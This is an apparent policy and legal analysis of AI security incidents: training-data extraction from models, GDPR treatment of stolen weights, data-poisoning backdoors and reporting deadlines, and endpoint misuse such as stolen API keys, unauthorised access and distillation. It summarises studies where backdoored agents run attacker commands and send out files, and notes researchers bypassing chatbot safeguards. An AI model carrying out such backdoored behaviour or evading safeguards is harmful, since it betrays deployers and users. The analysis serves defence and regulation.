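In the first large study, *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) recovered hundreds of training examples from GPT-2, some of which had appeared in only one training document. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) extracted gigabytes of training data from 17 open and semi-closed models by generating terabytes of text and comparing it with a large collection of likely training data. They also found an unusual kind of prompt that made ChatGPT stop responding conversationally and output training data 150 times more often than normal, according to *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024), a thesis by one of the team. This showed that training ChatGPT to behave as a polite assistant had not stopped it from reciting training data.

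Later work has found that memorisation varies widely between models and between texts. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues tested 14 open-weight models on 200 books and found that most of the models had not memorised most of the books. Llama 3.1 70B was an exception. Given the first few words of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, it produced a nearly perfect copy of the whole book.

Ahmed and colleagues then tested four commercial models in August and September 2025, working only through the companies' endpoints, and measured how much of a book each model reproduced in long, nearly exact passages. In the best runs, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced 95.8 percent of the same *Harry Potter* book, Gemini 2.5 Pro 76.8 percent, Grok 3 70.3 percent and GPT-4.1 4.0 percent. The team first had to bypass the safeguards of Claude and GPT-4.1, but Gemini and Grok complied when asked. The long Claude run cost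 about $120 and the Gemini run $2.44. Most attempts on other books recovered 10 percent or less. The researchers told the four companies on 9 September and waited 90 days before publishing. At the end of that period, the procedure still worked on some of the systems.

Medical records are a better guide than famous books to how readily models memorise personal data, because famous books are widely copied and quoted online and repetition makes memorisation more likely. Li, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*, trained models on 10,000 inpatient records from the Yale New Haven Health System to diagnose disease. The models reproduced 3,192 items of protected health information, the identifying details that American health-privacy law covers. The researchers also manually reviewed 200 outputs and found 98 further cases of potentially sensitive information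 that the legal definition does not list, such as family relationships and treatment details.

In *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs*, Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026) tested how much an attacker would need to know about a patient to extract sensitive diagnoses from a model. They trained an open-weight model, Qwen3.5-9B, on 378,035 identifiable notes about 26,948 patients of small family practices. They prompted it with increasing amounts of information about a patient and checked whether the notes it generated revealed such diagnoses. In the table, a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

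| What the attacker knows | Abortion | HIV | Average of six diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age, sex, marital status, occupation, number of children | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| The same, with the patient's name | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| The same, with name and some medicines | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| Name, date of birth, last visit, doctor and practice | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.74 |

Many appointment reminders include the details in the last row. When prompts contained those details, 95.9 percent of the model's outputs included text copied from the patient's notes, on average from nearly three different notes. To check that the outputs were not based only on age and sex, the researchers ran the same prompts for similar patients whose notes were not in the training data. For those patients, the HIV score was 0.32 lower and the abortion score was 0.29 lower.

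Much of the copied text was harmless, with 36 percent of the memorised tokens coming from templates, such as standard lists of symptoms the patient does not have. Ronaghi and colleagues also chose conditions that favour leakage. Every patient in the training set had at least one sensitive diagnosis, the notes still contained names, and the model had none of the later training that might make a chatbot refuse. The researchers therefore present their result as proof that such leakage can happen, not as an estimate of how often it does.

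### Is a model trained on personal data itself personal data?

In Opinion 28/2024, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB, 2024) held that models trained on personal data cannot always be considered anonymous and that national authorities should decide case by case. A model is anonymous only if it is insignificantly likely both that someone could extract personal data about people in the training set directly from the model and that someone could obtain such data, intentionally or not, by querying it. Authorities must consider all the means that the controller or another person is reasonably likely to use. The privacy professionals' association IAPP stresses that the controller has to demonstrate anonymity with evidence, so a developer that has never tested its model cannot rely on the lack of known leaks.

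Hamburg's data protection authority had taken the opposite view in a July 2024 discussion paper. It argued that a language model stores only fragments of words and numerical relations between them, which contain no information about a particular person, and that the model assembles any true statement about someone afresh. The authority accepted that researchers had extracted training data, but doubted that such attacks were practical enough to make the stored model personal data. On this view, the GDPR governs the training, prompts and outputs, but storing the model is not processing of personal data, so stealing the weights would not be a personal data breach.

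Hamburg's argument about fragments would also apply to a compressed patient list, which contains no readable names but is clearly personal data, because opening the file restores them. Unlike the contents of a compressed file, most of a model's training text is never recovered. Hamburg's second argument, about effort, is therefore better, but the effort depends on the model. An attack may cost $2.44 or take longer than the universe has existed. The EDPB's case-by-case test fits this evidence better than a general rule that models contain no personal data.

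Later developments have not settled the matter. According to Ahmed and colleagues, a German court held in *GEMA v. OpenAI* that text memorised in a model can itself be an infringing copy, although the ruling was under appeal when they wrote in January 2026. If the ruling stands, it is harder to maintain that the model stores only fragments, but copyright infringement does not depend on whether the text identifies anyone.

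In September 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case between the European Data Protection Supervisor and the Single Resolution Board, that coded data can be personal for an organisation that can identify the people it describes but not for a recipient with no reasonable means of doing so. The European Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal of November 2025 would add a similar test to the GDPR's definition of personal data. The proposal is not yet law, so the existing definition still applies.

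The test for anonymity depends on who holds the data, so a theft can change the result. A developer may have good grounds to call its model anonymous while customers can reach it only through an endpoint that filters names out of the answers and blocks anyone who sends thousands of odd prompts. A thief with a copy of the model can query it without those filters or limits. A developer that relied on these controls therefore cannot use its earlier assessment to show that the stolen model is anonymous.

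### A stolen model trained on hospital notes

Suppose a hospital trains an adapter for a free open-weight model on notes about 10,000 patients, so that the model can write discharge letters. An intruder copies the adapter but does not reach the notes. The intruder can still run the hospital's version of the model by downloading the base model and adding the adapter.

Under the EDPB's test, the hospital would have to show that the likelihood of extracting patient data from its model is insignificant. It could not show this if the model behaved like those that Li and colleagues trained on the same number of records. The opinion does not cover health data and other special categories, as Mondaq points out, but the anonymity test depends only on whether the data is personal, and a diagnosis linked to a named patient is. The theft would be a personal data breach, which the hospital would have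 to report unless it was unlikely to put the patients at risk.

The hospital must also tell the patients if the risk to them is likely to be high. The results of Ronaghi and colleagues suggest that the risk could be low or high, depending on what the person using the model already knows. A criminal abroad who knows nothing about the patients would learn little about any chosen one of them, but an estranged husband with an old appointment card might learn a great deal, and he could get the model if the thief posted it online. Since the hospital can neither retrieve the file nor find out who has it, assuming that only strangers will use it would be reckless. The hospital also cannot rely on the exemption for encrypted data. Encrypted text is safe because the thief lacks the key, whereas model weights, though they look just as meaningless, can be used without one.

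Before the theft, the hospital could have removed names and dates from the notes, limited how much any one record could influence the training, and tested the trained model with realistic prompts. The model might then pass the EDPB's test, but these steps would not guarantee it, because occupation, place and family history can still identify a patient whose name has been removed.

On the Hamburg view, the hospital does not have to report the theft of the adapter. If someone later uses the adapter to publish a patient's diagnosis, the published text is personal data, but the hospital could argue that it never lost any. For the patient, the effect would be much the same as if a file had been stolen. A hospital that wants to be safe should report the theft within 72 hours and state in the report that it is disputed whether the model contains personal data.

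California's statute defines a breach as an unauthorised acquisition of computerised data that compromises the security, confidentiality or integrity of personal information that the business maintains. Arguably, the weights need not be personal information themselves, as long as taking them compromises the confidentiality of the notes the hospital trained them on. This argument is awkward because the notes are still in the hospital's storage and nobody has read them there, but it avoids the dispute about what a model contains.

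### Whose data is affected

When a model is stolen, the victims are the people whose data someone can extract from it, and the developer may have no way to list them.

The hospital can try to extract the data itself, but a failed attempt is only weak evidence that the data can't be recovered. Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out that a passage one method doesn't extract may still be in the model. If a patient's diagnosis appears on average once in 100,000 queries, a hospital that sends 1,000 queries about each patient has about a 1 percent chance of seeing it. A thief who sends 300,000 queries about that patient has a 95 percent chance. For nearly every patient in this position, the hospital would find nothing, even though such a thief would probably recover the diagnosis.

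Even a successful attempt to extract training data can produce misleading results. In the family-practice study, 45 percent of the memorised passages appeared in the notes of more than one patient, so a match with a patient's file may reveal nothing about that patient. Models also invent plausible people, sometimes using a real person's name. Someone who finds a fabricated diagnosis under their own name has grounds for complaint, but their records were not in the stolen model. The number of patients affected in the Yale records may be lower than the 3,192 items, because one patient's record can contain several identifying details.

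If the hospital has kept its training list, or can rebuild it, it at least knows which 10,000 patients' notes it used. It can give that number to the authority as an upper limit and, if the risk is high, write to all of them. Many will receive a worrying letter about a model that retains nothing about them. But writing only to patients whose data the hospital managed to extract would make the number of letters depend on how hard it tried, which would reward a careless search. Being in the training set is the better criterion because the hospital can establish it from its own files within days.

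A developer that trained a general model on billions of web pages has no such list. It may not know which people the pages mention, and it has no addresses for most of them. To identify them, it would have to search the whole training set for personal data, which would itself be a large new use of that data. Its only realistic option is the public announcement that Article 34 allows in place of individual messages. The developer could disclose that someone has stolen a model, what kinds of sources it was trained on and what the developer has been able to extract from it so far. It could not tell readers whether the model contains something about them.

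## Poisoned training data

An attacker poisons training data by planting or altering some of the examples a model learns from, so that the finished model behaves as the attacker wants. This is a failure of integrity. The attacker need not take anything, and the harm comes later, from what the model does. If the poisoning creates a backdoor, the model may work normally for months until the attacker's chosen signal, called a trigger, appears in its input.

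### Where poison gets in

Pretraining, the first stage of training, uses huge amounts of text that developers collect mostly from public websites. Anyone who can publish on the web can try to poison this text without accessing the developer's systems.

Fine-tuning is a shorter, later stage of training that uses a smaller set of chosen examples, such as good answers to customers' questions. An attacker usually needs inside access to poison these examples, perhaps through a contractor who writes them. An intruder at a data supplier, as in the Mercor breach, might be able to alter examples as well as copy them.

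Companies also build AI systems from other people's model files and software. An attacker can train a backdoor into a model and offer the file for download, or hide malicious code in a library, as happened with LiteLLM. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) records whether the attacker in each attack trained the model or only supplied data to someone else who did. This difference affects an investigation because a developer that trained on poisoned data can search that data for the cause, while a company that downloaded a finished model has only the model file to examine.

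### The 250-document study

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested researchers' earlier assumption that an attacker had to control a certain percentage of the training data. If so, larger models would be harder to poison, because they train on more text. The team, from Anthropic, the UK government's AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and elsewhere, trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text.

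The backdoor was meant to make a model produce gibberish whenever its input contained a trigger phrase. The researchers measured this by perplexity, which is higher when text is harder to predict, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a success. The rise exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035 percent of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016 percent of the largest model's.

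The number of poisoned examples mattered more than their percentage of the training data in two further experiments. In one, the trigger made a partly trained open model switch from English to German. In the other, the team fine-tuned Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to answer harmful requests when the trigger was present. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to how often the trigger worked.

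The researchers acknowledge that they did not test whether a backdoor planted in pretraining survives realistic post-training, the later stages that turn a raw model into an assistant. They therefore did not demonstrate a complete attack on a finished product. Anthropic also says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for models above 13 billion parameters or for more harmful behaviour, such as writing insecure code, which earlier researchers found harder to plant.

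ExecutiveGov's *Securing Defense AI Against Data Manipulation* reports that an attacker need only post 250 documents online to backdoor a model of "any size". But the researchers put their documents straight into the training set, while an attacker who posts online depends on a developer collecting and keeping the text.

### Later results

Nicholas Carlini and colleagues argued in 2023 that attackers could realistically get text and images into training sets. According to Souly and colleagues, Carlini's group estimated that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5 percent of Wikipedia's text. The survey *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) cites a cost of about $60 to poison 0.01 percent of LAION-400M, a large image dataset.

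Wikipedia is only a small part of what models now train on, and the 2023 work did not test whether the poison would survive a developer's filters. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) tested this for comments on public web pages, simulating the posting to avoid harming real sites. About 3.4 percent of the pages they sampled had comment sections, 71.9 percent of the inserted comments survived conversion to plain text, and 5.5 percent of those passed the filters. Together, these rates give a comment aimed at a random page about a 0.13 percent chance of reaching the training set. The researchers conclude that an attacker would have to try between 100,000 and a million pages to get 250 documents through, which they consider feasible with automated accounts.

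Later studies disagree on whether poison survives post-training. Graf and colleagues trained models to favour one company over a rival and then gave them ordinary instruction training. The smallest model, with 65 million parameters, kept about 40 percent of the effect, but one with 709 million kept less than 15 percent. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, found that larger models were more vulnerable. They poisoned 0.1 percent of the pretraining text, about half a million documents, and then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that run commands on a computer. They gave each agent 32 attempts at every test prompt containing the trigger. The largest model, with 4 billion parameters, issued the attacker's command at least once on 92.7 percent of the prompts, compared with 13.1 percent for a model with 0.6 billion. With another kind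 of trigger, the largest model did so on only 10.5 percent of the prompts.

One possible explanation is that a general preference affects many ordinary answers, so later training has a chance to correct it, while a backdoor affects answers only when its trigger appears. The two teams also used very different models and measures, so neither result establishes what would happen in a commercial model.

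Hu and colleagues also tried 2,500 documents, with the weaker trigger and a single training run, and the agent issued the command on 1.4 percent of prompts. They used ten times as many documents as the 2025 study and got a much weaker result, so 250 should not be treated as a fixed threshold. That number was enough to produce gibberish in models that had not been through post-training.

Ordinary testing would not have revealed these backdoors. After pretraining, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5 percent on standard tests, and the clean model scored 58.3 percent. On a set of ordinary command-line tasks, the poisoned agents never issued the attacker's command.

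Poisoned data can also make a model worse in general, and this damage does depend on the percentage of data that is poisoned. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) found in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* that the loss of quality is roughly proportional to the poisoned share raised to some power. In a simple, smooth theory that power would be 2, so halving the share would cut the damage to a quarter. In their experiments the power was not a whole number, and it changed with the model's size and the length of training. A law that required reports only above a certain percentage of poisoned data might catch this kind of damage, but it would miss a backdoor made with a few hundred documents.

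### When the incident happens

A poisoning incident has at least five dates: when the attacker plants the data, when the developer collects it, when a model trains on it, when something triggers the resulting behaviour, and when someone discovers the poisoning. Different people control these steps, and most of them cannot see the steps they don't control.

Suppose an attacker posts poisoned documents on public websites on 3 February 2026. A developer downloads them on 20 April, along with billions of other pages, and trains a model on them from 1 June to 10 July. The model goes on sale in September. On 12 October a customer's agent reads a web page containing the trigger and sends some of the customer's files to the attacker. The customer notices an odd command but doesn't connect it with the model. On 7 December a university team emails the developer evidence of a backdoor, and on 10 December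 the developer's engineers reproduce it.

The table shows when a report would be due if the law allowed 72 hours from each of these moments.

| Clock starts at | Date | Report due | What the developer knows by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planting | 3 February | 6 February | Nothing; it does not yet have the data |
| Collection | 20 April | 23 April | Nothing; the documents are a tiny part of the download |
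| End of training | 10 July | 13 July | Nothing; the model passes its ordinary tests |
| Triggering | 12 October | 15 October | Nothing, unless the customer complains |
| Researchers' email | 7 December | 10 December | That outsiders claim to have found a backdoor |
| Confirmation | 10 December | 13 December | That the backdoor exists, though perhaps not where it came from |

If the reporting deadline ran from any of the first four moments, the developer could miss it before it had any way of knowing about the attack. The deadline has to run from when someone finds the backdoor, even though the authority then hears about it ten months after the attack began. It should also run from when the developer confirms the behaviour, even if the cause is still unknown, because finding a few hundred documents among billions could take months and may fail.

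The earlier dates still belong in the report. Other developers can use the date of planting to decide which copies of the web to distrust, the training dates identify the affected versions of the model, and customers can use the date of the first known triggering to decide how far back to search their logs. If the customer's files contained personal data, the customer may have its own duty under the GDPR, but it might not become aware of the breach until the developer's notice explains the odd command in October.

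### Three hard cases

#### Poison removed before training

If a developer finds poisoned documents in a dataset and deletes them before training, no model has learned from them, so the event looks like a near-miss, provided the developer removed enough of them. Suppose the attacker planted 1,000 documents and the filter caught 70 percent. The remaining 300 are more than the 250 that were enough to poison a model in Souly and colleagues' experiments.

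Filters leave some poisoned data behind. *TraceGuard* (2026) describes a filter that tries to estimate how much data to remove. In a test where half the data was poisoned, it caught about 92 percent of the poisoned data, and the attack still worked 4.4 percent of the time. Its developers acknowledge that it can miss small sets of poisoned examples, which matter most for backdoors, or remove a lot of clean data.

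An auditor who tests suspicious files by training a model on them alone may wrongly conclude that they are harmless. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on 5,000 lists of numbers written by another model that had been told to answer in German. The lists contained no German, and the model trained on them never answered in German. But when the researchers added 100,000 similar lists from a model without that instruction, the trained model gave German answers to 72 percent of the prompts that contained a particular name (the trigger) and to none of the others. Their explanation is that the contrast with clean examples lets the model connect the behaviour with the trigger. Adding clean examples had a similar but weaker effect on harmful behaviour, raising the rate of misaligned answers from 6.7 to 15.7 percent.

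A developer that removes poisoned data from its copy of a dataset may have suffered no incident, but other developers may still be training on the original. A near-miss report would help them more than it would help the developer that files it.

#### A backdoor found by outside researchers

A planted backdoor is evidence that an attacker has already changed the model's behaviour, even if nobody is known to have used it. The developer can still describe it as a flaw and deny that there has been an incident, but that response better suits an ordinary software bug, which usually starts as a mistake. Models can also pick up strange associations by accident, so a researcher's demonstration of a backdoor may not be enough to establish that anyone planted it.

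The developer should get a short time to check the claim, as the EDPB allows for suspected data breaches, but a quick check can easily miss real poisoning. Hu and colleagues planted a backdoor with 2,500 documents, and it activated on 1.4 percent of prompts. A developer that tried 50 prompts containing the right trigger, 32 times each, would still have about a 49 percent chance of never seeing it activate. Before closing the case, the developer should repeat the researchers' test at the same scale.

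#### A public page written to influence models

People can publish material aimed at AI models without breaking into any system. ExecutiveGov describes an attempt by the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites and social media accounts, to get models to repeat propaganda. Later research found popular chatbots citing the network's sites, but this does not prove that the sites were in anyone's training data, because a chatbot can cite a page it has just found through a web search. According to TechRadar's *Anti-AI activists want to corrupt the data models learn from*, activists have also called for people to publish corrupted material deliberately, and artists use a tool called Nightshade to make changes to their pictures that mislead models but are barely noticeable to people.

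The US federal definition of an incident requires that someone jeopardised a system's integrity without lawful authority, or violated a law or policy. An artist who alters her own pictures on her own website seems to have done neither, and the developer chose to collect them. Segre's *Envenenar la IA* notes that it is still debated whether such self-defence is legitimate and whether the creator might be liable if the altered model harms a third party.

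Whether a developer must report poisoned data should depend on what the model learned. A developer that finds slanted pages in its data can filter them out without telling anyone. If every page written to sway a model counted as an attack, developers would have to report most propaganda and a good deal of advertising. A developer that finds a working backdoor should report it, whether or not the author broke a rule. It would be odd to exempt a backdoor that makes agents send files to a stranger just because its author posted the text on his own blog. EU law already separates the developer's duty from the author's guilt in this way. Under Article 15(5) of the AI Act, as Segre explains, high-risk systems will have to resist attempts to manipulate their training data.

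### Is poisoning an unauthorised modification of the weights?

California's frontier AI law requires developers to report unauthorised modification of a frontier model's weights in certain circumstances. Breaking into a server and editing the weights file is plainly unauthorised modification. Data poisoning is a less clear case, because the developer itself ran the training that changed the weights.

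The argument for including poisoning is that the developer unknowingly carries out the attack. If someone swaps the bottles in a hospital pharmacy and a nurse gives a patient the wrong drug, the nurse's consent to the injection doesn't make it authorised. Similarly, a developer that agrees to train on what it takes to be ordinary text has not agreed to install a backdoor. Poisoning can also have the same result as editing the weights file directly, and it would be strange if the duty to report depended on the attacker's method.

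On the other side, "modification" suggests that an authorised version already existed. In pretraining there was none, because the model began as random numbers and learned the poison along with everything else. The word also appears in the law beside access and exfiltration, which are things an intruder does to existing weights. And the developer knowingly collected text from strangers. If a stranger's influence on that text made the resulting weights unauthorised, every large model would have unauthorised weights.

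When the poison comes from public websites, the case against calling it a "modification" seems stronger. That case is weaker for fine-tuning, where the developer starts with a finished model and someone may have broken into a supplier's systems to change the examples. The law's wording fits reasonably well there, since an approved version existed and the intruder had no right to touch the data that changed it. A developer with a poisoned pretraining run could argue in good faith that it has nothing to report under this heading. Legislators who want such reports should name poisoning in the statute rather than rely on a court to interpret "modification" broadly enough to cover it.

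### Who needs to know

Deployers, the companies that put the model in front of users, need to know first because they can switch it off or limit what it may do. Those who fine-tuned the model also need to know because their versions may have inherited the backdoor. Souly and colleagues found that further clean training slowly weakened a backdoor, but the backdoors that Hu and colleagues studied survived three stages of clean post-training. A company that has fine-tuned a poisoned model on its own harmless documents shouldn't assume that this removed the backdoor.

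Other users of the same dataset are the hardest to reach. They may compete with the developer that discovered the poisoning, they have no contract with it, and their models may have no visible connection to the poisoned one. The developer also has little to gain by telling them.

Notice of poisoned training data could work like a product recall, in which the manufacturer identifies the faulty batch, contacts buyers and offers a repair, a replacement or a refund. This suits a model that customers reach only through the developer's endpoint, because the developer knows who they are and can move them all to an earlier version in a day, as long as that version was not trained on the same data. It works less well for an open-weight model, because the developer may have no list of the people who downloaded it and no way to make them delete it.

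Software vulnerability notices do not depend on such a list. The maintainer publishes the affected versions and the remedy, and users check whether they are running an affected version. The same approach would work for datasets and open-weight models if users kept records of what they had trained on or downloaded. The notice could give the dataset's version and the hashes of the affected files. NIST's planned guidance may encourage such records. According to MeriTalk, the guidance would cover incidents involving training data and the AI supply chain, and NIST may add provenance records, which show where data and models came from, to its advice on logging.

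The analogy does not extend to the remedy. A software notice usually comes with a patch, but Graf and colleagues point out that a developer may have to retrain a poisoned model from scratch. Until the model is retrained, deployers can isolate the agent from important systems and have a person approve risky commands, as Hu and colleagues advise. Deployers cannot always block the trigger, because in Hu and colleagues' strongest attack it was ordinary text that users might type for innocent reasons.

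Publishing the trigger would let deployers search their logs for it, but would also show criminals how to use the backdoor. Software companies often privately warn the people who can fix a flaw, then publish the details once most users have installed the patch. With an open-weight model, that point may never come, because old copies stay in use and nobody can patch them. The developer could immediately publish the affected versions and a description of the behaviour, and give the trigger only to hosting companies and large deployers. Small companies that run their own copies would then know they have a problem but could not check whether anyone had exploited it.

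## Unauthorised use of inference endpoints

Inference endpoints are meant to be used by outsiders, unlike weights and training data, which developers try to keep private. Someone can therefore misuse an endpoint without breaking into anything, by sending the same kinds of requests as an honest customer. "API breach" covers at least five kinds of events, which differ in what the attacker gets and who is harmed.

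| Event | Loss | Who suffers | What the operator can do afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thieves run a model with a customer's credentials | Computing time | Whoever pays the bill, and the targets of what the thieves make | Cancel the credentials |
| Outsiders can read prompts, outputs or account data | Customers' privacy | Customers and the people they wrote about | Close the leak and warn them, but not recall the data |
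| People without clearance use a restricted model | Control over who has a dangerous ability | Anyone they use it against | Cut them off and read the logs |
| A rival distils the model through false accounts | Part of the developer's technical lead | Mainly the developer | Close the accounts, though the rival keeps the answers |
| Queries reveal some of the model's parameters | A trade secret | The developer | Change what the endpoint returns |

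### Stolen customer credentials

In late July 2024, Microsoft discovered that someone was using its customers' secret API keys to generate content it prohibits. According to Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025), filed in a federal court in Virginia, thieves had taken keys from several customers, including companies in Pennsylvania and New Jersey. They used the keys to generate thousands of harmful images through the Azure OpenAI Service, which runs OpenAI's models on Microsoft's cloud.

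Microsoft calls the group Storm-2139. *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025), a Microsoft blog post, divides the group's members into creators who wrote the tools, providers who adapted them and sold access, and users who made the images, often sexual ones of celebrities. The post attributes the thefts to credentials that customers had accidentally left in public places. In court the same day, Microsoft was more cautious and said it did not know exactly how the defendants had obtained all the keys.

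Cancelling a stolen key does not help the celebrities shown in images made with it, who may never have had an account with Microsoft. The theft of a key alone would probably not trigger the GDPR's breach articles or California's statute, because a key usually identifies a company's account, not a person. A stolen key also does not necessarily let the thief read the customer's earlier prompts. Microsoft says it stores prompts and outputs separately for up to 30 days to check for abuse, and that only authorised employees can read them. Because of this limit, if a thief starts using a key in May and Microsoft notices in late July, the prompts from May are no longer available to investigators.

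Microsoft sued in December 2024, but the complaint stayed under seal until mid-January, according to Akin Gump's *Microsoft Files Amended Complaint in Case Against Malicious Use* (2025). The public heard about the scheme more than five months after Microsoft did. The court let Microsoft seize a website the group relied on, and the secrecy probably helped, since a warning would have given the site's owners time to move. By late February, Microsoft was also preparing criminal referrals to American and foreign authorities. Its blog post does not give the date on which it told the customers whose keys the group had used. The description of the scheme comes from Microsoft's allegations, not a court's findings.

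### Exposed conversations and account data

In January 2025, Wiz found that anyone on the internet could open a database belonging to the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Fortune (2025) reports that it required no password and that the researchers found it "within minutes" of starting to look. The database held more than a million lines of logs, including users' conversations, secret keys and details of internal systems. Visitors also had full control over it, so they could have altered the records as well as read them.

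*DeepSeek Locked Down Public Database Access That Exposed Chat History* (Crouse, 2025) reports that Wiz told DeepSeek about the database, which DeepSeek promptly closed, and then announced the finding on 29 January. According to CyberInsider, the logs went back to 6 January, so these records were open for at most about three weeks. The log dates do not establish when the database first became reachable. The description of the contents comes from Wiz, whose discovery does not show whether anyone else had found the database earlier.

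Conversation logs are harder to describe in a breach notice than a customer table, which has a column for each type of information. People type all sorts of things into a chatbot, including their symptoms and other people's secrets. A Californian notice must list the types of information accurately, so a company with a million lines of logs would have to search its users' conversations, which intrudes further on their privacy. The logs also contain secret keys, which someone who finds them might use to get into other systems. The company has to replace the keys quickly, before it has worked out whose conversations were in the database.

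OpenAI's notice of November 2025 concerned much less sensitive data. Mixpanel, which provided analytics for OpenAI's website for API customers, learned on 9 November that an attacker had copied a dataset. It told OpenAI that it was investigating, and shared the dataset on 25 November. The next day OpenAI published *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025) and said it was notifying the affected people and organisations. The dataset contained names, email addresses, approximate locations, browser details and account numbers, but OpenAI said it contained no prompts, outputs, passwords or API keys.

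The California statute would probably not have required this notice, because it does not cover a name and email address without a password. The same data is personal under the GDPR, so OpenAI had to consider whether to report the incident if the dataset included any Europeans. OpenAI did not say when Mixpanel first warned it, so outsiders cannot work out when OpenAI's 72-hour GDPR reporting period began. Mixpanel took 16 days to supply the dataset, and OpenAI may not have known whom to notify until then.

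On 19 December OpenAI corrected the post, which had said that only API users were affected. Some ChatGPT users who had contacted the help centre or logged in to the API website were affected too. OpenAI says it had already notified these people in November. If so, the mistake did them little harm, but readers who used only ChatGPT had reason to think the original post did not concern them. The notice was otherwise unusually practical. It warned people to expect convincing fraudulent emails and told them they did not need to change their passwords or keys.

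### Access to a restricted model

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced that it would give a cybersecurity model, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected organisations for defensive work. The group included more than 40 organisations, according to Tech Brew (2026), and Anthropic did not plan to release this version to the public. A handful of people began using the model without authorisation the same day, according to Reuters' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026).

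The group belonged to a private Discord channel that collects information about unreleased models. The Next Web reports that its members apparently guessed the model's web address from the way Anthropic had named others. According to Fortune (2026), one member worked for Anthropic as an outside contractor, and the guess drew on information about Anthropic's practices that hackers had taken from Mercor, a data supplier. If this is right, the theft of Mercor's files in March helped the group reach a restricted model in April, although no breach statute would have covered an address format.

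Bloomberg published its story on 21 April, two weeks after the group got in. The group had shown Bloomberg's reporters screenshots and a live demonstration, which are good evidence of access. The claim that nobody used the model for cyberattacks is less well supported, because it seems to come from people with an interest in saying so. Anthropic told Bloomberg that it was investigating a report of access through a vendor's environment and had no evidence of any effect on its own systems. Its statement did not cover what the group asked the model to do. It is unclear whether Anthropic knew about the access before the reporters called.

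This event is less serious than a theft because the group used an endpoint and did not copy the weights. Anthropic can cut off the group's access and may be able to find out what it asked the model. But the access restriction was the safety measure, and it failed on the first day. Breach-notification law does not cover this failure because no personal data leaked, even though the consequences might have been serious if the group had intended harm.

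### Distillation through false accounts

Distillation means training a model on another model's answers so that it approximates the original. Developers routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, but rivals can also use the technique. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of distilling Claude without permission. It counted more than 13 million exchanges by MiniMax, 3.4 million by Moonshot and 150,000 by DeepSeek, through a total of about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

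Those figures work out to roughly 700 exchanges per account, which would not be unusual for a business customer. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, and it says the three companies used resellers that run large networks of accounts. One network had more than 20,000 accounts at a time and mixed the distillation requests with unrelated customers' traffic. The campaigns showed up in patterns across accounts, such as tens of thousands of variations on one prompt, all aimed at the same narrow skill.

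Anthropic says it identified the companies with high confidence from network addresses and data attached to the requests, and that other firms confirmed the identification in some cases. It did not publish the underlying records, so the counts and identifications depend on its own account. It said it was sharing technical details with other AI developers, cloud providers and "relevant authorities". It did not say when it first noticed the campaigns, but said it detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training.

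American agencies have since supported the accusation. In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused the same three companies, along with Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI, in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). Some of the advisory's details are hard to accept as written. It includes GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but R1 came out in early 2025 and OpenAI didn't release GPT-5 until that August. The agencies may have had later versions in mind, but the advisory should not be treated as independent proof of every date and model it lists.

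OpenAI described a more unusual campaign on 30 September. Some models write out private reasoning before they answer, and OpenAI sends this reasoning to the customer's software only in encrypted form. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* says that operators manipulated the company's models into reproducing it. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*, more than 4,000 users sent 16,000 such requests on 24 and 25 July, not all of which necessarily succeeded, and OpenAI had stopped the campaign by 28 July. OpenAI linked a core part of the campaign to people associated with Moonshot but offered no hard evidence, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026). Moonshot had denied in July that its Kimi K3 model was a product of distillation.

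OpenAI shared its findings with an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, and through government channels, and told the public 64 days after it stopped the campaign. It had published the Mixpanel notice one day after receiving the dataset. The longer delay is defensible because OpenAI says nobody gained direct access to stored conversations in the July campaign, so its users had no precaution to take comparable to watching for fraud after a criminal copies their email addresses. Other developers with similar endpoints were the ones who needed an early warning.

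Anthropic argues that distillation also endangers the public because distilled models are unlikely to retain the original's safeguards. This is plausible, since training a model on answers to coding questions does not teach it to refuse questions about weapons. But Anthropic's post includes no tests of distilled models, and the company that trains one can add its own safeguards.

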